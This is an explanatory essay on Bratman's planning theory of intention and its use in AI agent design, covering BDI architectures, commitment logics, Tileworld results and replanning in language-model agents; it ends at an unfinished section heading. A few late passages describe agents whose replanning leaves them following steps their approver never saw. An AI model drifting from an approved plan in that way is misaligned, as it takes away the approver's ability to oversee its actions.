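# Partial plans and the planning theory of intention applied to AI agents

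## Why are plans left partial, and what norms govern filling them in?

The planning theory of intention is a philosophical account of what it is to intend something and how intentions guide later thought. Michael Bratman set it out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He started from intentions for the future, whereas much earlier work had started from the intention in a present action. He treated these future intentions as elements of larger plans, most of which are partial, meaning that they settle some matters and leave others open. For example, a workshop organiser, whether a person or an AI agent working for one, might settle the date, city and spending limit well in advance without yet choosing the room, the caterer or the speakers' travel. The theory explains why it can be sensible to leave those choices open, and what the organiser has to do about them later.

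### Limits that favour partial plans

In 1992, Bratman asked, "Why don't we just cross our bridges when we come to them?" Makowski (2016) quotes this question in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* and gives Bratman's two reasons for planning ahead: deliberation takes time and attention, and intentions for the future let people organise their own actions and coordinate with others.

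In standard decision theory, an agent compares its available courses of action and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, grant that this may suit an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which could redo the comparison at every instant. Real agents take time to deliberate, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their assumptions. An organiser who reconsidered every morning whether a workshop was the best use of the season would still be deliberating when the last suitable room was booked. Coordination is another reason to settle some decisions early, since speakers cannot buy tickets for an event without a date.

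Both considerations favour settling things early, but neither explains why the organiser should not settle everything at once. Bratman and colleagues point out that planners also have limited knowledge and cannot foresee much of what will happen, so a highly detailed plan for the distant future is rarely worth the trouble. The stability of plans is a further reason to leave details open. The theory says a settled plan should resist reconsideration, so a planner who fixes a detail too early must either live with it or deliberate again.

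Plans can be partial in time or in structure. A temporally partial plan covers some stretches of time and not others, like a diary with a lecture in the morning, a meeting after lunch and nothing yet for the late afternoon. A structurally partial plan fixes an end but leaves the means to be decided later. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but puts off deciding which route to take and which credit card to use. Structural partiality matters more to the theory, and an AI agent's plan for the workshop is mostly partial in this way.

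Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes matters the planner will decide later from matters the planner never decides at all. The planner settles the first kind by forming a subplan, a more detailed plan for one part of the larger one. The second kind is settled only by acting. For example, a cook who intends to buy cheese for a pasta does not plan to buy a particular number of grams, although any cheese the cook buys will have some exact weight. Nor does the cook plan whether the pasta or the oil goes into the cart first.

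Subplans give a plan layers, and an agent can change a lower layer while keeping the one above it. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes a student who switches from criminal law to tort law but still plans to earn a law degree. The organiser who changes the caterer but keeps the workshop does the same. Whether someone has "stuck to the plan" can therefore have two true answers, depending on the layer.

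A partial plan is also different from what the philosopher Richard Holton calls a partial intention, which someone has when they pursue several alternative routes to one end without being fully committed to any of them. An organiser who asks two hotels to hold a room, meaning to release one, has a partial intention to use each. An organiser who has firmly decided on a hotel but has not thought about which of its rooms to take has a full intention and a partial plan. The difference affects what others may rely on. A speaker who books a bed in one of the two hotels risks choosing the one the organiser releases. Once the organiser has decided on a hotel, a speaker can book there without that risk, even if the remaining arrangements are sketchy.

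### What a plan does to later thinking

Once the organiser has settled on the workshop, her question narrows from what would be good to do with those days to how to get a room. In the theory's terms, the partial plan poses a problem of means. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who has decided to read a certain book today and must work out whether to borrow it from the library or buy it. Without the intention, that person would not face this problem, only an indefinitely long list of things they might do with the afternoon.

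The plan also narrows the options the planner considers. She rules out those that conflict with what she has already settled before weighing them, so she never considers a splendid hall that is free only in the wrong week. The saving in effort comes from this filter, which must take much less effort to run than full deliberation to be worthwhile. Designers of software agents later had to build such a filter, as the next section describes. Cariani qualifies this account by noting that people do deliberate about options they may never need, as when someone plans a bike ride for a dry Saturday and a museum trip for a wet one. Even then, the plan limits which contingencies are worth considering.

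A third use of a settled plan is as a basis for further reasoning. The organiser can assume that the workshop will take place on the chosen date and tell her colleagues she is busy then.

The more detailed a plan is, the more options it filters out. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, someone plans to spend all her cash at lunch. This conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, because she could use a credit card. Keeping such options open is a practical reason to add details late, in addition to the planner's limited knowledge.

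### The norms

Means-end coherence requires a planner to settle on means in time for her plan to succeed. She violates this norm when she intends an end, believes that some step is necessary for it, believes that she will take the step only if she intends it now, and still does not intend it. Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman's 2018 collection of essays, states the requirement without any reference to time, so that whoever intends an end and knows that a step is necessary must intend the step. Read strictly, this version would count many sensible planners as incoherent because they have not yet turned to steps they know are necessary. Under the timed version, the organiser may leave the catering alone for weeks. She becomes incoherent if the caterers' last ordering date arrives and she still has no intention about food while intending to feed everyone.

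She can fix this by either ordering or giving up on feeding them. The norm forbids a combination of attitudes but does not determine which one she should drop. Much of the later argument about bootstrapping depends on this.

Consistency requires that all of an agent's plans could be carried out together if the agent's beliefs were true. If the organiser intends to seat forty people in a room that she wrongly believes holds fifty, her plan is consistent even if the room turns out to be too small. If she believes the room holds thirty, her plan is inconsistent even if that belief is false. The norm assesses how a planner's attitudes fit together. It also permits many completions (fully specified ways of carrying the plan out) that are consistent with everything settled so far, including some that a person who approved the plan would have hated.

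Agglomeration is the norm that if it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another, it should be rational to intend both together. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* lists it with the other norms as part of how plans guide thought. An organiser who intends to spend most of the budget on the room, and separately intends to spend most of it on travel, violates this norm even if each intention is fine on its own. The norm does not apply to goals and hopes. As Bratman observes, people commonly have ends they know they cannot all achieve. The organiser may want each of two famous speakers for the single opening slot, and may even ask both whether they are interested, but she cannot rationally intend that both fill it.

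Stability is the norm that a settled plan stays settled unless there is sufficient cause to reopen it. A planner who reopened the date at every small piece of news would lose the benefit of having fixed it. This norm is compatible with the duty to keep filling the plan in, even though adding a room and a caterer changes the plan somewhat. Bratman explains in a note to the 2017 essay that an intention can persist while subplans fill it in. Booking a room in the chosen city is a refinement because it adds detail and drops nothing already settled. Changing the city is a revision, so it requires sufficient cause.

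According to a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman holds that these requirements are part of what it is to have a plan, and that someone who disregards them shows a kind of incompetence as an agent.

### Reopening what was settled

Cariani separates the question of when a planner should reconsider a settled decision from the question of how to revise the rest of the plan if that decision changes. People often conflate the two when they talk about "changing the plan". In Cariani's example, a traveller has train tickets and a hotel for a Broadway musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a show in the Washington area. The traveller might reconsider and still go to New York. The hotel and train bookings must change only if the traveller chooses the concert.

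Reflection, habit or a general policy can determine whether a planner reconsiders a plan. In the reflective case, the organiser considers whether to reopen the choice of city and weighs the effort of doing so against the possible benefit. Far more often, she responds out of habit. When she hears that a slightly cheaper hall is available, she may carry on (nonreflective nonreconsideration) or start comparing prices (nonreflective reconsideration), without having decided to do either. A planner can also apply a general policy she adopted earlier, such as never reopening a booking for a small saving, without weighing the case afresh.

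The nonreflective cases are the hard ones to assess because there is no reasoning to evaluate. Bratman's solution has two tiers. The upper tier assesses whether a habit of reopening plans in some circumstances and leaving them alone in others would serve the agent well over the long run. The lower tier assesses what the agent does on a particular occasion by whether it follows from a good habit. An organiser with a good habit of ignoring small savings was therefore rational to ignore the cheaper hall, even if five minutes' thought would have been worthwhile on that occasion. Habits vary in how readily they lead an agent to reopen a plan. In a passage from the 1987 book that Makowski quotes, Bratman imagines one planner who reopens a plan at the slightest divergence from what he expected and another who would do so only for something like an earthquake. Which habit is better depends on how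 often unexpected events that matter occur and how much time and effort it takes to reconsider.

In an old dispute about utilitarianism, J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" if they follow a generally useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good. The obvious worry about plans is similar. If a habit of sticking to plans is useful on the whole, must a planner stick to a plan that she can see is now the worse choice? Bratman says no, and restricts the two-tier test to cases where the planner is not deliberating at the time. Once she has reopened the question and found the alternative better, the general usefulness of the habit doesn't count. Bratman contrasted this with an unrestricted version, attributed to Edward McClennen, in which the benefits of being a steadfast planner still count when she reflects. Critics disputed the attribution. The restriction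 seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves the norm of stability with little force once a planner has started to reconsider.

Another criticism holds that the habits hardly matter. Any system whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its thinking, and while it considers one matter, the others stay as they were. Limited speed therefore gives both people and machines some stability. This is true, but scheduling explains only why plans persist for a while, not how long they should. A fast agent with spare time could reconsider the choice of city a thousand times an hour.

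Makowski argues that Bratman's account of stability favours inertia too much. Bratman supports stability on three grounds: acting on a plan changes the world in ways that make it more sensible to continue, which he calls the snowball effect; reconsidering takes time and effort; and a limited agent does better with habits that favour leaving plans alone. Makowski notes that all three favour keeping a plan, while reasonable stability should include readiness to change it. He also thinks the account neglects plans that people abandon without reconsidering them, which happens often in unstable surroundings. He proposes a further norm for plans, plasticity, which requires a planner to keep checking the whole chain of intentions against the demands of the environment. It is not obvious that a separate norm is needed, since the two-tier test already evaluates habits by whether they work in the agent's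 actual circumstances. But Makowski is right that a complex plan can fail at many more points than a single intention can, and that Bratman moves between the two without much comment.

### Can a plan create its own reasons?

Suppose the organiser decides, for no good reason, to hold the workshop on a ferry. If an intention is itself a reason to act, she has gained a reason to hold it there merely by deciding to. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone, Bratman included, agrees that it cannot be right.

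The early reply relies on the different roles of plans and deliberation. A plan provides what Bratman calls framework reasons, which affect which problems the planner takes up and which options she admits. Her desires and beliefs supply the weights when she compares those options. Intending to use a ferry puts the organiser under pressure to find one or drop the idea, but it doesn't strengthen the case for using a ferry.

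This holds up well so long as the plan stays closed, but the critics have a good example for when the question is reopened. It would be odd for a driver who chose one of two highways earlier in the day, and is now reconsidering from scratch, to count the earlier choice in that highway's favour. It would be like citing last night's guess about who will win a game as evidence that they will. The consequences of the choice can count, however. If the organiser has paid the ferry company a non-refundable deposit, the deposit bears on what to do, regardless of who paid it or why. It helps to separate the two when judging how firmly an agent is committed, because the bare decision gives the agent little reason to continue on reflection, while the money spent may give it a great deal.

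Some philosophers look for a middle position, in which a decision creates a second-order reason not to reweigh the considerations, because the planner has already weighed them. On this view, a decision divides thinking between earlier and later times. That fits the workshop rather well, though the view needs an account of when the earlier thinking was good enough to rely on.

Kieran Setiya found a harder version of the bootstrapping problem. Suppose there is a reason to be means-end coherent, and that one can comply either by taking the means or by dropping the end. Someone who cannot drop the end, perhaps because of an addiction, can comply only by taking the means. The reason for coherence then seems to become a reason to take the means, however bad the end is. Bratman's 2009 essay *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* takes up this argument. The reply depends on what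 grounds the norms, which was by then the main point in dispute.

### Are the norms a myth?

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny argued that there are no norms of coherence over and above the ordinary reasons for and against acting. If the organiser of a workshop has good reason to hold it, she has reason to get a room, because holding it requires one. If she has no good reason to hold it, she should drop it. Either way, if she intends to hold the workshop but neglects the room, we can explain her mistake without mentioning coherence. On their view, there seems to be a separate norm because incoherence is a reliable sign of some other mistake.

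This view is harder to defend when reasons don't settle a choice. If two rooms are equally good, the organiser has sufficient reason to choose either, so neither intention alone would be a mistake, but intending to hold the same session in both plainly would be. A defender of the myth view can answer that a second intention that cannot be carried out does no good and may do harm. That is probably true in most cases, but it explains the mistake by the usefulness of having consistent intentions rather than by the merits of the rooms. That explanation is close to Bratman's starting point.

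Bratman first defended these norms as useful. Agents with limited time who need to coordinate do much better if they plan, and planning works only if they follow the norms. The reviewer in Metapsychology thinks this defence is enough and doesn't see why Bratman came to want more, since someone who ignores means-end coherence will fail to get what she is after. The problem, which Smart raised, is that a general practice can be well worth having even when a particular breach of it does no harm. The general usefulness of coherence therefore doesn't explain why a planner should be coherent in a particular case.

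The 2009 essay offers an answer for the particular case. An agent governs itself when its own standpoint guides its thought and action, and this requires a standpoint coherent enough for there to be a fact about where the agent stands. An organiser who intends to hold the workshop but refuses every necessary means has no clear position on whether to hold it. So if she has reason to govern herself, she normally has reason to be coherent here and now. This also answers Setiya. Someone who cannot give up an end cannot govern himself with respect to it, so he lacks the reason that would have supported taking the means.

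Two objections to this argument have persisted. First, some incoherence seems to leave a person's standpoint intact. An organiser who absent-mindedly lets the catering deadline pass still has a clear position on whether to provide lunch. Second, ambivalence, being torn between two things one cares about, also leaves a person without a clear standpoint, so the argument appears to imply that ambivalence is as serious a fault as having contradictory plans. Harry Frankfurt, on whose notion of a standpoint Bratman draws, would accept that and call ambivalence a disease of the will, but to most people it seems a reasonable response to a hard choice.

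In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks whether a planning agent would still accept the norms after reflecting on them. She might, if she found that they serve her purposes in general and are part of governing her own life. The argument from usefulness applies to an AI agent that books workshops much as it does to a person, because the agent has limited computing time and works in a world that changes while it computes. The argument from self-governance is harder to apply, because it requires an agent with a standpoint of its own, and whether current systems have one is disputed.

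### Keeping to a plan over time

Plans can be coherent at each moment and still be unstable over time. Bratman's example is Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. The two values are not comparable, so neither choice is a mistake. He decides to stay, later thinks again, and decides to go. Each time he acts on something he really values, and no single decision is irrational by the tests so far, but if he keeps switching he will accomplish neither. Bratman calls this shuffling. An organiser who switched every few days between two equally good cities would be doing the same thing.

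In an earlier essay, Bratman argued against shuffling on the grounds that the purpose of intentions is to settle matters. He no longer thinks this argument conclusive, because a critic can reply that intentions settle matters only for as long as the planner thinks the balance of reasons strongly favours them. He therefore turns to an analogy with people acting together, whose subplans have to mesh. A person who follows through on a plan acts "together" with her earlier self, in a metaphorical sense for which Bratman gives specific conditions. Shuffling breaks off that collaboration and so weakens her self-governance over time.

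That explains why shuffling damages something, but not yet why the planner should care. Bratman is wary of resting the case on a taste for mental tidiness. The 2017 essay proposes that a self-governing planner has governing her own life over time as one of her ends. Other concerns can outweigh this end, and sticking to a plan despite conclusive reasons against it is mere stubbornness. But the end of self-governance can tip the balance for someone who decides in the morning to have only one drink at that evening's party and, once there, thinks several would be a good idea.

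Having made a plan should not always tip the balance towards carrying it out. In a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, a person gets a large reward for deciding now to drink a disgusting toxin later, and receives it before the time for drinking comes. Almost everyone says she should not drink once she has the reward, although drinking would carry out her plan. Bratman separates this case from the partygoer's by considering how the planner will feel when the plan is over. The partygoer will be glad she kept her resolution, while the toxin drinker will regret having followed through. On this view, stability supports keeping to a plan that the planner can expect to endorse at its end. The test seems to give the right verdicts in both cases, but it makes commitment depend on predicting one's own later attitudes, which may be hard when most of the plan's details are still missing.

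### Norms on belief instead

A rival explanation, called cognitivism, accepts these norms but derives them from norms on belief. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Setiya have each defended some version of the idea that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If so, consistency of plans is largely consistency of belief. An organiser who intends to be in two cities at noon believes that she will be in both, so her beliefs contradict each other. Means-end coherence follows in a similar way. If she intends to hold a workshop, she believes that it will happen. If she also believes that it won't happen unless she books a room, that she will book one only if she intends to, and that she has no such intention, her beliefs are inconsistent. Cognitivism is attractive because hardly anyone doubts that beliefs should be consistent.

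Bratman objects that the match between intention and belief is too loose. People intend things that they are not confident of doing, such as stopping at a shop on the way home when they know how often they forget. They also make mistakes about their own intentions. Suppose the organiser wrongly believes that she has decided on a caterer. Her beliefs may then be fully coherent while her plan lacks a necessary means, and a norm on belief alone would miss that fault. This second objection is the more damaging, and it also applies to software agents. An agent's record may list the caterer as booked when nothing in the agent is set to make the booking, and tidying up the record would not get the caterer booked.

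### Whether planning needs a state of its own

The discussion so far has assumed that an intention is a state of mind, distinct from the action it leads to, but Elizabeth Anscombe did not start from that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the philosophy of intention as a search for what unites three things: intending to do something in the future, doing something with a further intention, and doing something intentionally. It quotes Anscombe's warning that the word does not simply have a different meaning in each case. Her approach, which Michael Thompson has developed, treats an action under way, and the order among its parts, as the basic case. The organiser is ringing hotels because she is looking for a room, and is looking for a room because she is organising a workshop. Each "because" explains an action by a larger one already in progress. On this view, an intention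 for the future is the early part of such an action, and no separate state of mind is needed.

On this view, a partial plan is an unfinished action. If the agent doesn't find the means in time, the action goes wrong in the same way as building a wall and leaving it half finished, so no special norm on plans is needed to explain the failure. Minimalists hold a related position because they favour a simpler theory. Judgements and actions must be subject to rational requirements in any case, so a theory that can derive everything else from those requirements should not add a third set for intentions about the future.

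Bratman's case against Thompson's view dates from his original decision to start with intentions for the future. An organiser may have settled on next year's workshop but taken no steps to organise it, yet she already turns down invitations for those days and tells colleagues that she will be busy. Thompson can describe her as in the early stages of organising it, but those stages contain no steps, only a commitment that shapes what else she considers, which is very nearly Bratman's description. The accounts differ more over an action that is well advanced. Someone who treats the workshop as a single unfolding action will look for its unity in what the organiser is doing and why, while someone who thinks in terms of plan states will look at what she has settled and what she has left open.

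Cariani thinks that this kind of question loses most of its importance for artificial agents. He addresses a related question, whether intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires, and argues that a designer need not care. The designer needs to know whether it is useful to give some states the special role of posing problems and ruling out options. If it is, the design should distinguish those states from others, whether or not they reduce to beliefs and desires.

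## How was the planning theory built into software agents?

Bratman, Israel and Pollack wrote their 1988 paper partly as a design for a machine. The design, now usually called IRMA, stores an agent's beliefs, desires and partial plans separately and runs five processes on them. In this literature, an agent "believes" whatever its stored model of the world contains, whether or not it has a mind.

### From options to intentions

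Suppose a software agent is organising the workshop for someone who has approved the city, the date and a spending limit. The means-end reasoner starts from this plan and looks for ends that still lack a means. The workshop needs a room and the plan doesn't include one, so the reasoner proposes options, such as three hotels. The opportunity analyser starts from changes in the world. When a university in the city advertises a free lecture hall, the analyser proposes it, even though nobody was looking for one.

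Both processes send their options to the compatibility filter, which compares each with what the plan already settles. The filter removes a hotel that has space only in the following week. The remaining options go to deliberation, which weighs them using the agent's beliefs and desires and produces a new intention, such as to use the lecture hall. That intention joins the plan. The hall has no projector, so the cycle starts again.

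A filter without exceptions would make the agent too rigid. If the university offers to pay for everything provided the workshop moves by a day, the compatibility filter rejects the offer because the plan fixes the date. The filter override mechanism checks the same options in parallel for features that justify reopening a plan, such as a saving of more than half the budget. When it finds one, the agent deliberates about both the offer and the part of the plan that conflicts with it. Otherwise, the agent drops the offer without deliberating.

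Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if its override reopens plans readily and bold if it rarely does. A cautious agent wastes effort whenever it deliberates and then keeps its plan. A bold agent loses out whenever it ignores an option it would have chosen after deliberating. No setting avoids both mistakes, because an agent would have to deliberate about every option to be sure which ones deserve deliberation.

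The design leaves the override conditions to the agent's builder. Cariani finds that later proposals either suit only one task or take too much computing. He suggests that an agent should reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can check with almost no effort. Price is such a dimension for a venue, but the speakers' comfort probably isn't, so an agent with this rule would reconsider its plans more readily for a cheap hall than for a pleasant one.

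The 1988 design does not distinguish what an approver accepted from what the agent added later. Once the agent has decided on the lecture hall, the filter protects that choice just as it protects the date.

### Goals that persist

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, used a formal logic to state when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, writes out as three conditions on an agent x and a state of affairs p:

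- GOAL(x, LATER p): the agent has the goal that p should come true later.
- BEL(x, ¬p): the agent believes that p is not true now.
- BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) ): the agent will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

On this account, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal to do the action after believing, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. If an agent intends to book a room and books one through an accidental click, it has a room but has not carried out its intention.

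An agent committed in this way would go on organising a workshop that nobody wanted any more. Cohen and Levesque call such commitment fanatical and also allow a goal to depend on a further condition, q. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) treats q as the agent's reason for keeping the goal, so the agent may also drop the goal once it believes q is false. Goals can then form a chain. If the agent wants a hotel only so long as it wants the workshop, it is free to give up the hotel when it gives up the workshop.

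Let q be "the approver still wants this". The agent must persist through setbacks, and it cannot abandon the workshop merely because something more attractive turns up. But whether it may stop depends on what it believes about q, and the definition doesn't require it to check that belief. The agent therefore stays committed if the approver changes her mind and tells nobody, and it may stop if it misreads an irritable email as a cancellation.

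It also permits the agent to stop without requiring it to. Once the agent believes that the approver has lost interest, the persistence clause no longer constrains the goal, so an agent that carried on would not violate the definition. A designer who wants the agent to stop has to add a rule for that. The agent's commitments also depend on what "this" refers to. If it refers to the workshop as a whole, q remains true when the approver still wants the workshop but dislikes the chosen hotel, so the agent stays committed to the hotel. Each part of the plan that should depend on her wishes needs its own condition.

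Levesque and colleagues devised a joint version of the persistent goal for teams, which handles a mistaken release better. Their example is a convoy of two cars in which the driver behind doesn't know the way. If each driver merely intends to do his part, the leader may see the follower pull over, conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Under a joint commitment, a member who privately finds that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires the goal of making this known to the other. Private doubts about q don't release anyone, because the commitment lasts until both believe that q is false and each knows that the other does. An agent jointly committed with its approver therefore could not act on a guess that she had lost interest without first settling the matter with her.

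### Singh's objections

Munindar Singh found in 1992 that the logic had some absurd consequences. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody holds an unachieved goal forever, so an agent with a persistent goal must eventually drop it. If the agent never comes to believe the goal is impossible, it can drop the goal only by believing that it has succeeded. If its beliefs on the subject are always true, it has then succeeded, whether or not it tried. In Singh's example, which Creel retells, someone has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. Under these assumptions, Kohl gets there even though neither he nor the person with the goal has tried.

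Singh also showed that an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that its object is not yet true, and the agent has just done the action. Another objection, which bears directly on partial plans, is that the original definition requires an agent to know every step in advance to fulfil an intention. An agent with two intentions must therefore already know how it will interleave them. An organiser who plans to book a room and invite speakers, but lets the order depend on which hotel or speaker answers first, would not count as fulfilling those intentions.

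Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repair this in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* by separating weak from strong intention. The paper shares its title with Creel's earlier thesis. Someone with a weak intention is committed to bringing about an outcome but needn't yet have a full plan. Someone with a strong intention also believes that a particular course of action, which is about to begin, will produce the outcome. The paper also assumes that agents do not put off acting forever, which deals with Kohl. For repeated actions, it ties each intention to its expected result, so a lumberjack can intend one chop after another because each makes a deeper cut. Weak intention is much closer to Bratman's partial plan than the original definition was, although it leaves out the pressure on an agent to find the means before it is too late.

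### Three strategies of commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a state in its own right and do not define it from belief and goal. They picture the future as a tree. An outcome is inevitable if it occurs on every branch and optional if it occurs on at least one, and ◇φ means that φ comes true at some point. Their strategies for keeping an intention share one form:

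INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U *release* )

An agent that intends φ to come true on every branch will keep that intention, whatever happens, until (U) the release condition holds. The strategies differ only in their release conditions.

| Commitment | Release condition | The agent keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | it believes that φ has come true |
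| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | it believes that φ has come true, or no longer believes that φ is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | it believes that φ has come true, or no longer has φ as a goal |

If every venue in the city closes, a blindly committed agent keeps looking for a room, while a single-minded one stops. If the approver cancels the workshop, a single-minded agent carries on because it still believes the workshop is possible. Only an open-minded agent can stop, and only if its goals change when the approver's do. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It would accept the cancellation, but it would stay with the hotel it had chosen as long as the workshop went ahead.

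Rao and Georgeff match Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, but the two differ when the agent is uncertain. A single-minded agent looking for a room may give up as soon as it stops believing that one can be found, even if it merely doesn't know, whereas a fanatical agent must continue until it believes that there will never be one.

In their first theorems, which share the weakness Singh found, they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They concede that the proof does not use the link between intending and acting. A stronger theorem covers a single-minded agent that performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about where those actions lead.

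The logic handles side effects better. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled and be certain that it will hurt, without intending the pain.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Software agents based on the planning theory are called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. An early example, Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, was first applied to detecting faults on NASA's Space Shuttle. BDI agents choose recipes from a library written by a programmer and seldom invent plans themselves. Many steps in a recipe are themselves goals, and the agent picks a recipe for each of these goals only when it reaches it, so its plan stays partial until late in its execution.

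At each turn of the basic loop, the agent takes in new information, updates its beliefs and tests whether to reconsider. This test determines how bold the agent is, meaning how rarely it reconsiders. If it does reconsider, it generates options, chooses among them and replans if its present plan no longer fits. Either way, it then carries out the next action.

Pollack and Ringuette introduced a simulated world called Tileworld in 1990 for experiments on such designs. An agent on a grid earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and vanish as it works. Kinny and Georgeff used Tileworld in 1991 to compare bold and cautious agents. A decade later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a version without tiles, in which the agent only had to reach the holes. Their grid was 20 squares wide, and each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and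 960 time steps. They varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps, and ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps for each setting. The bold agent never replanned before finishing a plan, and the cautious agent replanned before every action. An agent's score was the share of the available points it collected.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. When a plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent was hurt most, because it spent those steps before every move. Both results fit Bratman's view that the best habit depends on the surroundings. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is puzzling when planning takes no time, since it cannot come from time saved by planning less. Schut and Wooldridge offer only the intuition that sticking to a plan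 is better when little changes.

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which kept going if its chosen hole was nearer than the average distance across the grid divided by the estimated number of new holes. It beat both fixed agents when planning took no time. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves. It also became less committed as planning grew slower, which is surprising because Bratman counts the time and effort of reconsidering as a reason for stability. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more changes in the world while a slow agent plans. But the rule they gave the agent in Tileworld for deciding whether to keep going ignores planning time, so the result may reflect that omission more than a general truth about commitment.

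*An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports the same advantage for caution in a fast-changing flight simulation. The more cautious agents dropped a subtask whenever something it depended on had changed. This takes less computation than rethinking everything, and it suits a partial plan because a new fact usually affects only some of the branches.

### Plans as resources

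While these designs were being developed, other researchers argued that they gave plans the wrong role. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people struggling with a photocopier whose help system tried to infer their plans. She argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action but do not control it. A canoeist may plan a route through rapids, but in the water she relies on her skill and responds to what the river is doing. The plan helps her get into a good position to use that skill.

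*What Are Plans For?* (1990), by Philip Agre and David Chapman, contrasts plans as programs, which a machine executes step by step, with plans as communications, which an agent has to interpret. Directions to a station, for example, help only someone who can recognise the right corner and get round a closed road, and no list of directions could fully explain how to do that.

Partial plans already meet much of this criticism. Bratman's planner leaves many details until the moment of acting and never plans some of them at all, so his theory allows for the canoeist's strokes. He and Suchman also agree that a plan is useful even though it doesn't determine what happens, but they disagree about what it does settle. The compatibility filter needs a plan definite enough for a machine to compare options with it, whereas on Suchman's view people work out in each situation what the plan requires. If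 an approver's plan specifies a "central" venue, somebody has to judge whether a hall across the river counts before a consistency check can begin. The criticism also applies more strongly to the software than to the philosophy, since a library of recipes is a collection of small programs, even if the agent chooses among them late.

### What language-model agents keep

An agent built on a language model can hold its plan as ordinary text and reread it at each step. Such a plan is closer to Agre and Chapman's idea of plans as communications than to a library of recipes. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a common pattern called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, so that each result can affect the next step. ReAct does not by itself discourage the agent from reconsidering earlier decisions.

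Nowaczyk proposes restoring the older structure around the model. Beliefs become memory, desires become goals and constraints, and intentions become active plans and queued tool calls. Adoption filters, which may include human approval, determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention. Monitors then check whether circumstances still support it, and a reconsideration policy sets when the agent replans. Nowaczyk offers this as design advice and doesn't establish how many deployed agents work this way. The design gives a human approver a role that the 1988 architecture lacked, but only when the agent adopts an intention, before it has filled in most of the plan. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a hybrid closer to the older structure, which keeps a BDI agent and lets people instruct it in natural language.

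Designers of newer agents still have to choose between boldness and caution. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots and computer-using agents, lists as an open problem how long an agent should act before observing and replanning. Robots that commit to a long sequence of movements act smoothly but respond late when something changes, while those that replan after every small movement are slow and hesitant.

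In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) says that many deployed agents follow simple conventions, such as retrying a failed step a fixed number of times or always replanning. Tewari adds that researchers in the BDI tradition asked whether an agent should deliberate again but did not compare ways of changing a broken plan. In Tewari's model, an agent can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal. The value of repairing or replanning is the value of the resulting plan, minus the computing cost and a "stability price" for each changed action. This price represents the trouble that changes cause people who approved the plan or rely on it. If planning has no computing cost and the stability price is zero, the agent never has a reason to keep the old plan. Planning that takes little computation thus removes one of Bratman's two reasons for commitment, the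 effort of deliberation, but leaves the other, coordination. The designer has to set the stability price, however, and if it is zero, the agent will give no weight to the fact that a plan was approved.

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) disrupted the itineraries of travel-planning agents and found that local and hierarchical repair made fewer edits than full replanning. Tewari reports that, on the same benchmark, replanning changed six to nine slots in an itinerary while repair changed one or two, and that no method was best in every case.

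Tewari's model favors replanning because it assumes that a fresh plan is the best one available. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared the plans of web-browsing agents before and after they had explored a site and replanned. The agents completed more of their subgoals with the new plans, but those plans resembled human plans less. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. For plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Someone who had approved the agent after reading only the first plan would have ended up with an agent that did its task better but followed steps she had not seen.

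## Which completions does a partial plan allow?

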